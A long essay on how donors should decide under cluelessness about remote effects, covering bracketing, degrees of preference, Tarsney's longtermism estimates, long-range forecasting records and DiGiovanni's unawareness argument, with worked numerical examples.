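Bias is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance is how much the predictions would change if someone fitted the model to new data. Including the driver's weight in the model barely reduces the bias but increases the variance. Robots with inaccurate models did better with shorter planning horizons for much the same reason.

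An invented example shows when this would justify ignoring the nets' remote effects. Suppose a donor faces many choices like this one, each with a near gain of 1. The remote effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 10, and the donor's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 200. Both are normally distributed. A donor who ignores the estimates and always gives will gain 1 per choice on average, while a donor who takes them at face value will gain only 0.7. But if the remote effects average −5, always giving will lose 4 per choice on average, and taking the estimates at face value will lose only about 1.8.

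Ignoring remote effects is therefore a good procedure only if they average close enough to zero, and the arguments about population and politics leave that in doubt. Someone predicting how long a car will last can test a model on other cars. Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge that nobody can test models of long-term effects this way, and nobody can test the practice of ignoring those effects either.

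They reply that a good procedure must do more than lead to the best act. For example, an investor who buys the best available shares because he hears voices has made the right choice irrationally. But they defend simple rules because such rules save effort or lead to better decisions, and for a consequentialist, a better decision is one with better expected results, including remote ones.

Under Thorstad and Mogensen's advice, the best use of a sum of money can also depend on how many donors hold it. A million donors with $500 each might all buy nets after a quick comparison, while a single donor with $500 million should do much more research and might choose something else. This difference is reasonable if research is expensive, but the million donors would do better to pool their money and share the cost. Research has its own unknown remote effects, so they don't expect it to remove cluelessness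 completely.

### Leaving out what one is clueless about

A donor might instead say, "I know the nets will help these children, and I have no idea about the rest, so I'll decide based on the children." In 2025, Kollin and colleagues turned this idea into two formal theories, which they call bracketing. Under the bottom-up theory, the donor sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. Under the top-down theory, the donor looks for the largest groups of people whose combined welfare is clearly better under one option. An option wins if it is better for at least one of these groups and the other option is better for none of them.

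The two theories can conflict. Suppose a gift will help Ann, and how it affects Ben and Cat depends on whether a river floods. The donor has no idea how likely a flood is.

| Choice | River | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | Floods | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Give | Doesn't flood | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Don't give | Floods | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Don't give | Doesn't flood | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

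Ann is certainly better off with the gift. Ben is better off with it only if the chance of a flood is above 60%, and Cat only if it is below 40%. The bottom-up donor therefore sets Ben and Cat aside and gives. The top-down donor sees that the three people's total is clearly higher without the gift, and doesn't give.

Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down theory because the bottom-up theory can recommend an option that is certain to produce less welfare. A pseudonymous essay defending the bottom-up theory shared second place in a 2026 competition (results in Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). Its author argues that reasons to help come from individual people. Given what the donor knows, neither Ben nor Cat could complain about either choice, but Ann could complain if the donor didn't give. Most consequentialists will still find it hard to accept an option that they know will produce less welfare.

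The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who was one of the judges, raised a different problem. Let "Twiggy" name whichever person would be at 6 if the donor didn't give. The gift will certainly make Twiggy worse off by 6 and the other person better off by 4. When people are picked out this way, nobody's interests are unclear, and the verdict reverses so that the bottom-up donor shouldn't give, even though only the names have changed.

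This matters for the nets because some future people will be born only if the donor gives, and others only if the donor doesn't. Anthony DiGiovanni, another judge and one of the theory's developers, doubts that any well-motivated form of bracketing will give a verdict on the nets. The nets seem good for some future people and bad for others, and the donor is clueless about the balance. Bracketing regions of space and time instead of people might give a verdict more often, but a donor can't help a region.

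Both forms of bracketing can also produce circular preferences. In the next table, a separate event determines whether each child gets the lower or the higher figure, and the donor knows nothing about how likely these events are.

| Gift | First child | Second child | Third child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 11 | 5 | 0 or 10 |
| B | 0 or 10 | 1 or 11 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 0 or 10 | 1 or 11 |

The first child is certainly better off by 1 with A than with B, and it is unclear whether A or B is better for the others, so the donor prefers A to B. For the same reason, the donor prefers B to C because of the second child, and C to A because of the third. A donor could avoid paying for a circle of swaps by choosing a plan in advance and sticking to it, as with Elga's bets.

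Bracketing can favour research, but only if the research is reliable enough. If the donor treats the people affected by the nets' remote effects as one group, a study that settled whether the nets help or harm them would clearly be better for them than giving at once, so the donor would count that benefit. But if the study was right only 55% of the time, it would be unclear whether the group would do better with the study or with an immediate gift. The donor would then set the group aside, consider only that the study might deprive children of nets, and give at once.

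### Preferring one option to some degree

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, keeps the range of expected utilities but rejects how maximality uses it. Suppose a group of people will be tortured for life unless someone intervenes, and the expected effect of intervening ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, because one probability function is enough to block a preference for intervening, however strongly the others support it.

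A tiny change in the evidence can also have a huge effect. If the lowest probability in the nets example rises from 0.449 to 0.451, the lowest expected utility rises from −0.02 to 0.02, and a gift that was optional becomes compulsory. Vinding proposes that preferences should come in degrees. When the range includes both positive and negative values, the degree to which an act is better than doing nothing is

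D = (lowest + highest) / (highest − lowest)

D is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if it is all below. With the change from 0.449 to 0.451, D rises only from 0.987 to 1. With the original range of −1 to 3, D is 2/4 = 0.5, so the donor has a moderate preference for giving.

When the remote effects are large, a tiny change in the probabilities can overturn the verdict. If the effects are 10,000 units either way, D falls to 0.0005. If the lowest probability is then 0.3999 instead of 0.4, the range becomes −2,001 to 2,001 and the preference disappears. Jesse Clifton, the third judge and another of bracketing's developers, objects more generally that the edges of the range are so fuzzy that a donor won't be able to say that one option is better even to some degree. Vinding accepts that D can be too vague to use when it is close to zero, but thinks this leaves far fewer cases undecided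 than maximality does.

Mogensen wondered what a degree of preference means, since whether one act is at least as good as another seems to be a yes-or-no question. Vinding suggests that the degree could determine how much to stake on an option. But a donor making one gift needs to know only which option ranks higher, and under the rule that depends on the midpoint of the range. Thorstad and Mogensen had already criticised rules based only on the best and worst expected values, because such rules leave out everything in between.

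Vinding compares any two options by dividing the difference between their midpoints by half the combined width of their ranges. If one option is better on every function, the donor fully prefers it. This ordering by midpoints is never circular, but Clifton points out another fault, which is that the order can reverse when we include something the donor's choice doesn't affect. Suppose that three probability functions give one gift expected utilities of 2, 0 and 0, and another gift 0, 1 and 1. The midpoints are 1 and ½, which favours the first gift. Suppose also that something else will happen whichever gift the donor makes, and that the same functions value it at 0, 10 and −10. Including it makes the totals 2, 10 and −10 for the first gift, and 0, 11 and −9 for the second. The midpoints are now 0 and 1, which favours the second gift.

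Vinding replies that the background may be relevant to what we should expect overall. That is hard to believe when the background could be a war on another continent that neither gift will affect. Clifton prefers to take the midpoint of the differences between the gifts, which the background can't change, but admits that this version can produce circular preferences.

Vinding would put much of a donor's effort into research, and into building up money and skilled people for better-informed donors to direct later. These should remain useful if a new argument reverses the case for a particular charity. In a comment on the essay, DiGiovanni objects that this strategy would have large unintended effects, which could leave even the degree of preference too vague to use. Vinding answers that such effects weaken the case for research but don't remove it. The donor can at least expect results within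 a few years from some research, such as studies of how birth rates respond when fewer children die.

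## A gift meant for the far future: does value grow faster than predictability falls

A donor who worries about the long-run effects of bed nets might choose gifts for their long-run effects instead. Suppose this donor gives a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction, hoping to benefit people over millions of years. Far more people could live in that time than are alive today, but the donor is less able to predict the gift's effects further into the future. The gift's value depends on whether the potential benefits grow faster than predictability falls.

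### Weighing stakes by reliability

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When Decay Meets Stakes*, proposes a simple model. The reliability of a forecast h years ahead falls as e⁻ᵏʰ, and the amount at stake grows as hᵇ. The weighted value of effects h years ahead is then proportional to

hᵇ e⁻ᵏʰ

If a gift's value after h years grows as h^b and the reliability of our predictions falls as e^(−kh), the product of the two peaks at h = b/k. If b is 3, as it might be if people spread through space in every direction, and reliability falls by about 1% a year (k = 0.01), the peak comes at 300 years.

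| Years ahead | Stakes (100 years = 1) | Reliability | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 27 | 0.050 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.045 |
| 3,000 | 27,000 | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻⁹ |

About 65% of the total value comes after the peak, but 99% of the total arrives within roughly 1,000 years. The total is proportional to 6/k⁴, so fading reliability keeps it finite but doesn't necessarily make it small. If k were one-tenth as large, the total would be 10,000 times larger.

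If the stakes grow exponentially, as eᵍʰ, the weighted value is e⁽ᵍ⁻ᵏ⁾ʰ, which has no peak. With g at 3% a year and k at 2%, effects 100 years ahead count 2.7 times as much as effects now, and later effects count for even more. With k at 5%, effects 100 years ahead count only 0.14 times as much. If g stayed above k forever, the total would be infinite, and Savage declined to compare acts with infinite expected utility.

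But growth like that can't last. At 1% a year, the stakes would multiply by more than 10⁴³ in 10,000 years. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential decay in predictability would eventually outweigh that growth.

### Tarsney's comparison

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their acts might affect the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney tests this view by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Spending the money on public health in poor countries would save about 333 lives and provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on, for example, research into new pandemics might slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

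The donor's gift matters only if the world is better in the target state (survival), the gift makes that state more likely, and the difference lasts. If a donor gets a law passed, it may be repealed, or it might have passed ten years later anyway. Either way, the donor's effect soon ends. Extinction is much harder to reverse, so Tarsney expects preventing it to have longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions.

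Even so, later events could cancel the effect of the gift. A catastrophe could still destroy humanity. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ, the same curve along which reliability falls in the simple model.

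Tarsney thinks that how long effects last is connected to how well people can predict them, though the two may seem separate. Someone who knew the objective chance of every result could write a book of instructions for putting humanity on a good course, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade people to follow them. People's effects on the far future are fragile largely because they don't know which changes would last.

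Tarsney deliberately uses a low estimate of how much the gift raises the chance of survival. If everyone on Earth worked only on this for a thousand years, they could surely raise that chance by at least 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, which gives an increase of 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

### Staying on Earth or settling the stars

In Tarsney's steady-state model, people stay on Earth and keep producing 6 billion years of healthy life every year, for up to 500 million years. While its effect lasts, the gift adds an expected 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ = 0.00012 years of healthy life per year. It does better than the 10,000 years from public health only if its effect lasts more than about 83 million years on average, which requires r to be below 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since a new intelligent species might evolve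 on Earth more often than once in 83 million years.

In the cubic-growth model, people begin settling other stars in a thousand years' time. They travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The gift's expected value is

p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ n(st)] e⁻ʳᵗ dt

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, vₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, vₛ is the value produced around each settled star, and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance that settlers moving at speed s have covered by time t. The break-even rate is now 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event in about 7,400 years. The next table gives the value of the gift as a multiple of the public health gift.

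| Average time between cancelling events | Staying on Earth | Settling the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With one event every 100,000 years, the yearly contribution peaks after 300,000 years, as b/k predicts, and 99% of the value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney concludes that longtermists should perhaps plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

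Most estimates of today's extinction risk are at least 0.0001 a year, and the most pessimistic one Tarsney found, from the astronomer Martin Rees, works out at about 0.007. If the risk stayed at Rees's level, public health would be the better choice even in the cubic-growth model. But p could be much higher than Tarsney assumes. If it were 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as today, the break-even rate would be about 0.006 a year even if no one settled beyond the solar system.

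### A verdict that rests on tiny probabilities

A donor who doesn't know r should average the gift's value over the possible values of r, and that average depends mostly on the lowest ones. Suppose the donor thinks the cubic-growth model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and that, if it is, cancelling events have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being at least a million years apart. The chance of both is one in a million, but the gift would then be worth at least 47 million times as much as the public health gift. This possibility alone makes the gift's expected value at least 47 times as high.

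Tarsney considers both of these chances conservative. The figure rises to 160 billion if we also allow for faster travel and a one in a million chance that people will build computers around the stars to run vast numbers of happy simulated minds. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of such computers could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would invalidate the figure of 160 billion but not the figure of 47.

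Tarsney is uneasy about a case for longtermism that depends on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, a dependence philosophers call fanaticism. To measure it, he suggests removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and finding how large that probability must be before the choice changes. It might be around 10⁻¹⁸ or less on cautious assumptions, and 10⁻⁸ or more for someone optimistic about survival and space settlement. There is no agreement on whether such a small number should worry anyone, or how small it would have to be.

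The gift's chance of preventing extinction is tiny mainly because the gift is small, much as one vote is unlikely to decide an election. A donor can accept that without being a fanatic, because many gifts together could make a difference. The one in a million chance of living in a favourable world is more troubling, because all the gifts depend on it. If people never settle the stars, more donors won't help. Even if all of humanity worked on survival for a thousand years, the chance of both making the difference and living in a favourable world would be only 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸.

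Expected utility does give a consistent answer here. But if this favourable world is the only one that counts, the research has higher expected utility than public health only if that world's probability is above about 1 in 47 million. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 1 in 10 million from 1 in 100 million for events like these, and Thorstad and Mogensen objected to precise probabilities for this reason.

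### How much one safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that even if extinction risk is high, reducing it is the best way of doing good only if people today can reduce it substantially and lastingly. Such an ability would make this a very unusual period of history. Friederich finds the argument persuasive.

Later risk matters so much because, whatever the level of risk, making one century safe adds only one century's worth of value if the same risk returns afterwards. Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is 20% in each century. The expected value of the future is then 0.8v + 0.64v + …, or 4v. Removing this century's risk raises that to 5v, a gain of v. If the risk is only 1% per century, the future is worth 99v, and removing this century's risk again adds v.

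But suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. The future is then worth 8,000v, and removing this century's risk raises that to 10,000v. Astronomical gains therefore require either that later centuries become much safer or that their value keeps growing, as it does when people settle other star systems.

Tarsney gives reasons to doubt that later centuries will be safer. Most of the threats that worry people now were unimaginable a century ago, so new technology may bring new ones. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but much less from engineered pathogens or hostile AI. A donor who is unsure can again take an average. Even a 1% chance that later centuries are as safe as in the example would make removing this century's risk worth about 20v. That is far more than v, but much less than the value we would get by assuming that safety is certain.

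### When the gift does the opposite

So far, we have assumed that the gift reduces the risk at least slightly. Friederich questions this in reply to Greaves, who suggests that donors can respond to complex cluelessness by choosing gifts for their long-term effects from the start. A medieval peasant could hardly have found a way to improve people's lives a thousand years later. Friederich allows that people today may be in a better position, if extinction risk is unusually high now or if AI will soon lock in humanity's values for a very long time. Donors would still need a reliable chain of causes from their gift to the distant result.

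Research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, could reduce the harm from climate change. But governments that expect geoengineering to work may cut emissions less, and the particles would also change rainfall. A small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions before anyone knew whether geoengineering would do more good than harm. GiveWell, by contrast, could check the Against Malaria Foundation's record for side effects such as insecticide resistance and damage to local net sellers, and concluded that they were unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

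Other attempts to prevent catastrophe could backfire too. Cutting nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting, because the other side would have less left to retaliate with. Research on dangerous pathogens could cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. A careful AI company that races to stay ahead of careless rivals could bring dangerous AI sooner. Even publicising a neglected risk may give someone the idea of causing the disaster.

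Larger stakes don't answer this objection, because they increase the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. If a gift has a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is a fifth of the intended one, which would still be easily large enough on Tarsney's largest figures. But if the evidence also allows a 60% chance of harm, the expected value may be enormously good or bad. The donor then faces the same problem as with the bed nets, where a range of probabilities gave no clear answer, but with more at stake.

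Tarsney raises the related worry that humanity's survival may not be lastingly good. If future civilisations drift between good and terrible institutions, the expected value of keeping them going could be close to zero. He replies that it would be a strange coincidence if the good and the bad almost exactly balanced. This is a reason to doubt that the value is zero, but not to think it is positive.

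### How far ahead people can forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts, which lasted almost 20 years and led to a book in 2005. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that each expert rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election. Experts had trouble outperforming people from other fields, even on questions in their own field, and had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates. They were also less accurate the further ahead they forecast. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy had declined toward chance five years out, but Tarsney points out that the forecasts were still significantly better than chance at that point.

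Most of those forecasts covered no more than five years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored a smaller set that reached 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked 47 people in total which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 34 people in the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. The table gives each group's average squared error, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate forecast had the benefit of hindsight because it used the actual frequency of change in each period.

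| Topic and distance | Specialists | Others | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists had given an average probability of 72% to countries that did become nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to those that did not. This is real foresight, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers, and Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than anyone else.

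The researchers also extended the error curves beyond 25 years. Forecasts about borders would become no better than always answering 50% after a little more than 50 years, while forecasts about nuclear weapons would still be better than that after 100. Always answering 50% is an easy standard to beat when events are rare. If 12% of countries change, always predicting no change gives an error of only 0.12.

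In 1997, the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 100 years. The nuclear specialists averaged 40% and the others 42%, so knowing which group forecasts better would hardly change the estimate. Nobody can fully score these forecasts until 2097.

More recent results cover shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, did about equally well overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the specialists gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language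 models later reached on three tests, and the superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. AI could shape the next thousand years, and within three years its progress had badly surprised some of the people with the best forecasting records.

AI systems may become better forecasters than people, but language models are too new to have a track record spanning decades. Testing them on older questions is difficult because their training data may include the outcomes.

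Older predictions by people don't fill the gap. Many are too vague to score, as Luke Muehlhauser explains in a 2019 survey for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and some can't be checked because nobody kept the necessary figures. Tarsney knows of no body of forecasts that looks more than a century ahead and could be used to judge accuracy over that span. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the 25-year study, calls even that study's forecasts medium-term.

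Longtermists need to know the rate of events that may be thousands or millions of years apart, and a 25-year record is too short to show it. Humanity's past offers a little evidence. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, which would be almost impossible if natural disasters had a 1 in 7,400 chance of causing our extinction each year. But the record doesn't cover dangers people have only just invented, and people could only ever observe a record in which their species had survived.

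### Which predictions to pay for

*When Decay Meets Stakes* recommends measuring how fast reliability falls by scoring forecasts about the next five or ten years and linking them into chains. One forecast might be about how many countries adopt a laboratory safety standard by 2030, and the next about how many laboratories report accidents by 2035. If a chain has five independent links, each with an 80% chance of holding, all five have about a 33% chance of holding. The links often share causes, so the true figure may be higher. This method would improve forecasts over decades, but a rate measured over ten years may not hold for a thousand.

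A donor can learn more by asking whether the gift will backfire than by asking how long its benefits will last. Suppose the research is worth 47 times as much as the public health gift if it works, does equal harm if it backfires, and has a 60% chance of working. Its expected value is 0.6 × 47 − 0.4 × 47 = 9.4 public health gifts. If a study could show in advance whether the research would backfire, the donor could switch to public health in that case and expect 0.6 × 47 + 0.4 × 1 = 28.6, so the study would be worth 19.2 public health gifts.

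Now suppose the donor is sure the gift won't backfire, and its expected value of 47 comes entirely from a one-in-a-million chance of a very favourable future. If a study revealed whether that future was coming, the donor would almost always give the money to public health instead. The study would raise the expected value only from 47 to about 48.

No study could settle either question completely. But some of the ways a gift might backfire, such as an accident at a laboratory it funded, would show up within a few years, soon enough for forecasters to find out whether they were right.

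## Choosing a cause when some consequences have not been thought of

The donor who paid for research to prevent extinction could at least list some ways the gift might backfire. People choosing a cause can also overlook an effect that would reverse their choice if they thought of it. Suppose a group that wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals plans a campaign against eating beef. The group expects fewer cattle to suffer if people buy less beef, but it hasn't considered that many of these people will eat more chicken instead.

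It takes nearly 200 chickens to produce as much meat as one cow, according to Faunalytics' *Quantifying The Small Body Problem* (2025). The campaign will therefore increase the number of animals killed if chicken replaces more than about 1/200 of the lost beef. The threshold is higher if the group counts days of life on a farm. If a beef cow lives for 500 days and a chicken for 45, the chickens that replace one cow live for a total of 200 × 45 = 9,000 days. The campaign then increases the total days animals spend on farms if chicken replaces more than 500/9,000, or 1/18, of the beef.

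Faunalytics pooled studies of efforts to reduce consumption of animal products. It found no overall fall in consumption and no overall evidence that people switch to smaller animals, though in some studies they did switch. Once the group has thought of the switch to chicken, it can pay for a trial to find out how common the switch is, which it had no reason to do before.

Large institutions can make the same oversight. In *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026*, Bryant (2026) warns that a university or government that looks only at carbon footprints may replace beef with chicken or fish, a change that affects many more animals.

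Further considerations could change the verdict again. Raising cattle, especially on grass, may reduce wild animals' suffering, according to Reducing Suffering's *How much direct suffering is caused by various animal foods*. According to Reducing Suffering's *Vegetarianism and wild animals*, the uncertainty about how chicken farming affects wild invertebrates is about as large as the chickens' own suffering.

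### Why expected utility has no place for the discovery

An agent needs a list of outcomes to calculate expected utility. New evidence can move probability from one outcome on the list to another, but it can't add an outcome. If the group's list contains only "people eat less meat" and "people ignore us", no amount of evidence will lead the group to assign any probability to "people eat chicken".

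The group could add "something else" to its list of possible outcomes. It can assign this outcome a probability, but it is hard to say how good the outcome would be. If the campaign is worth 5 when things go as expected, and something else happens 10% of the time, the campaign's expected utility is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1u, where u is the value of something else. This is positive only if u is above −45, and the group has no way of knowing whether it is.

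Ben West points out a different gap. The group may have known all along that people who give up beef eat other meat, and that chickens are small. Standard theory assumes that an agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. On that assumption, someone who puts the two facts together for the group gives it no new evidence, so its estimate shouldn't change, even though the group would be foolish not to change it.

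Kochov (2009) proved in *A Model of Limited Foresight* that an agent with an incomplete list also behaves differently over time from any agent in the standard theory. One gamble in the paper pays $10 in period 2 if a coin lands heads, or in period 3 if it lands tails. Someone who doesn't mind waiting should value it at exactly $10, whatever they believe about the coin.

A second gamble also pays $10 in total, but a later event determines when. In a simplified version, a second coin toss decides whether the money comes in period 3 or period 4. A person who hasn't thought of the second toss sees two possible payments but doesn't realize that one of them must arrive. If they are cautious, they will pay less than $10 for the gamble. After the first toss, they understand the second one and value the gamble at $10 however the first coin landed. Doubt about probabilities can't explain the low price,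 because the total is $10 in every case.

Kochov's theorem concerns agents who meet three conditions:

1. The agent treats two options alike if they pay the same in every case that is still possible. Kochov calls this "consequentialism", in a technical sense that has nothing to do with ethics.
2. The agent's ranking of certain payments doesn't depend on the time or on what has happened.
3. If the agent will find one option at least as good as another whatever happens next, it already finds it at least as good now. This is dynamic consistency.

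Such an agent must value the second gamble at $10 from the start. By the end, it knows which payments it is getting, so by the first condition the gamble is as good as those payments would be if they were certain. By the second condition, the payments are equally good however the coins landed. By the third condition, the gamble must then have the same value one period earlier, and so on back to the start, so the agent acts as if it had foreseen everything.

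Expected utility with ordinary updating meets all three conditions. So do the recursive models that use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. (A recursive model values a plan by working backwards from what it will be worth later.) A range of probabilities in such a model therefore can't represent an event that the agent hasn't foreseen. The distinction between unforeseen events and events of unclear probability is also the main contribution of *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018).

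Kochov responds by weakening dynamic consistency. The agent keeps to its plans when they depend only on events it has foreseen, but may reverse them when something unforeseen changes its view of the world. The reversal is harmless because the agent could not have predicted it. But the model also makes the agent cautious about whatever it doesn't understand, which is little help in choosing a cause, because the group might have overlooked good effects as well as bad ones, and cancelling the campaign also has effects the group has overlooked.

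### Reverse Bayesianism

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule for what to believe after discovering a new possibility. The agent keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities, just as in ordinary updating it keeps those of the possibilities it hasn't ruled out.

Suppose the group gave its campaign a 60% chance of reducing meat eating and a 40% chance of having no effect. It then thinks of the switch to chicken and gives it a 50% chance. The two old outcomes have to share the other 50% in the same 3 to 2 ratio, so their chances become 30% and 20%.

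The rule keeps the group's beliefs orderly, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get. Sometimes the old ratio should change as well. When the group thinks of chicken, it may realise that giving up beef is easier than it had assumed, which makes it less likely that people will ignore the campaign. The rule also applies only after a discovery, so it doesn't help a group that suspects it has overlooked something but has to decide what to do today.

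### DiGiovanni's argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, who helped develop bracketing, argues that unawareness leaves people with no impartial altruistic reason, on balance, to prefer any act to any other. Impartial altruists count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. In a summary published in June 2026, DiGiovanni divides the argument into three premises.

According to the normative premise, an agent is justified in preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds only if it in some sense expects that an idealised version of itself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in favour of A isn't enough, but the agent doesn't have to calculate anything. DiGiovanni puts "expect" in quotation marks and admits that its exact meaning here is unclear.

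According to the conceptual premise, an agent with a coarse enough understanding of the consequences has no grounds for expecting A's idealised value to be higher than, lower than or equal to B's. It shouldn't give each act a single expected value or always force itself to make a best guess. An outcome like "people come to care more about animals" covers a huge range of futures, some wonderful and some terrible. Its value depends on how the agent fills in the details, and DiGiovanni thinks any way of doing so would be arbitrary. Unawareness differs in this way from ordinary uncertainty, in which an agent can at least specify the outcomes it is weighing.

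The empirical premise is that people's understanding is this coarse for every pair of acts. Nobody has thought of some outcomes, and people can describe others only in crude groups. The possibilities people do think of may be a biased sample, perhaps because people tend to notice the interesting ones. Altruists have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their views, which suggests that more remain undiscovered. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering the value of science.

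If all three premises are true, no one is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. DiGiovanni stresses that this removes only one kind of reason. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate. The argument doesn't recommend doing nothing either, because it also removes the impartial case for inaction. A campaigner could therefore go on helping animals out of compassion. This is little help to a strict consequentialist, because consequentialism doesn't count the reasons that remain.

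### How often verdicts reverse

The record of past reversals is open to dispute. In the question session *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), West asked for the clearest example of a consideration that had reversed a confident verdict. DiGiovanni suggested the switch from beef to smaller animals. West replied that this did not surprise him, because he had probably read about it in a 2007 essay, so people who got it wrong had misjudged a known risk. He added that effective altruists now seem to discuss much the same considerations as they did in 2016, only more precisely.

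DiGiovanni answered that many such people were only coarsely aware of the risk. They knew a plan might backfire but hadn't pictured how, so they gave the possibility too little weight. That is plausible, but if vague awareness counts as unawareness, almost any badly misjudged risk supports the empirical premise that people can't foresee what matters.

### Objections that DiGiovanni had already answered

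Some critics object that people always have to choose something, so no two acts can be incomparable. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give people a reason to favor either option. This seems right, since someone forced to name the winner of a race between two horses they know nothing about has no more reason to name one than the other.

MacAskill has suggested that unknown harms and benefits cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which are greater is different from having reason to think they are equal. Discovering a new possibility also changes what an agent should believe about those still undiscovered, so the agent can no longer treat unknown harms and benefits as symmetric. One commenter saw this as good news, because an agent that knew the direction of its error could correct it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence about the direction is mixed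 and nobody knows how to weigh it.

Gregory Lewis argues that intuitions about which act is better are probably slightly more accurate than chance, as forecasts about politics are, and that this slight advantage is enough to base a choice on. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has checked an intuition about total consequences against the truth. The record of short-range forecasting is some evidence for Lewis, but an agent has to weigh it against the biases that affect which possibilities come to mind, and there is no clear way to do that.

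The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a harder problem. People also overlook possibilities and lack precise models in everyday decisions, yet presumably they aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. On this view, two acts become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and comparisons of total consequences are well past that point because people understand the mechanisms so poorly. This gives a principled basis for drawing a line between comparable and incomparable acts, but no way to measure which side a decision falls on. Two people may accept everything DiGiovanni says about coarseness and still disagree about which side the campaign against beef is on.

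DiGiovanni thinks that if the argument fails, it matters where. Someone who sets aside the effects they are clueless about should probably favour causes with near-term benefits. Someone who trusts best guesses has to include every consideration in the guess, however strange. And if some cautious strategy, such as saving money until people know more, is justified without arbitrary guesses, altruists should choose it over more popular projects that rely on them.

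### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. It published a selection of them around an event from 17 to 23 August 2026 (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). West, whose essay the judges shortlisted, treats unawareness as a shortage of computation, like a chess player's ignorance of how the game will end. The group knew the facts about beef and chicken but had not yet combined them.

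Let v be the group's present estimate of how much better one act is than another, and V the verdict it would reach after unlimited reflection on the evidence it already has. Let R be the expected total of the squares of all its future revisions. West shows that the chance of a reversal, in which V favours the other act, is at most

1 / [1 + (v/√R)²]

If the estimated lead is twice √R, the chance is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 1 in 5. If it is three times √R, the chance is at most 1 in 10.

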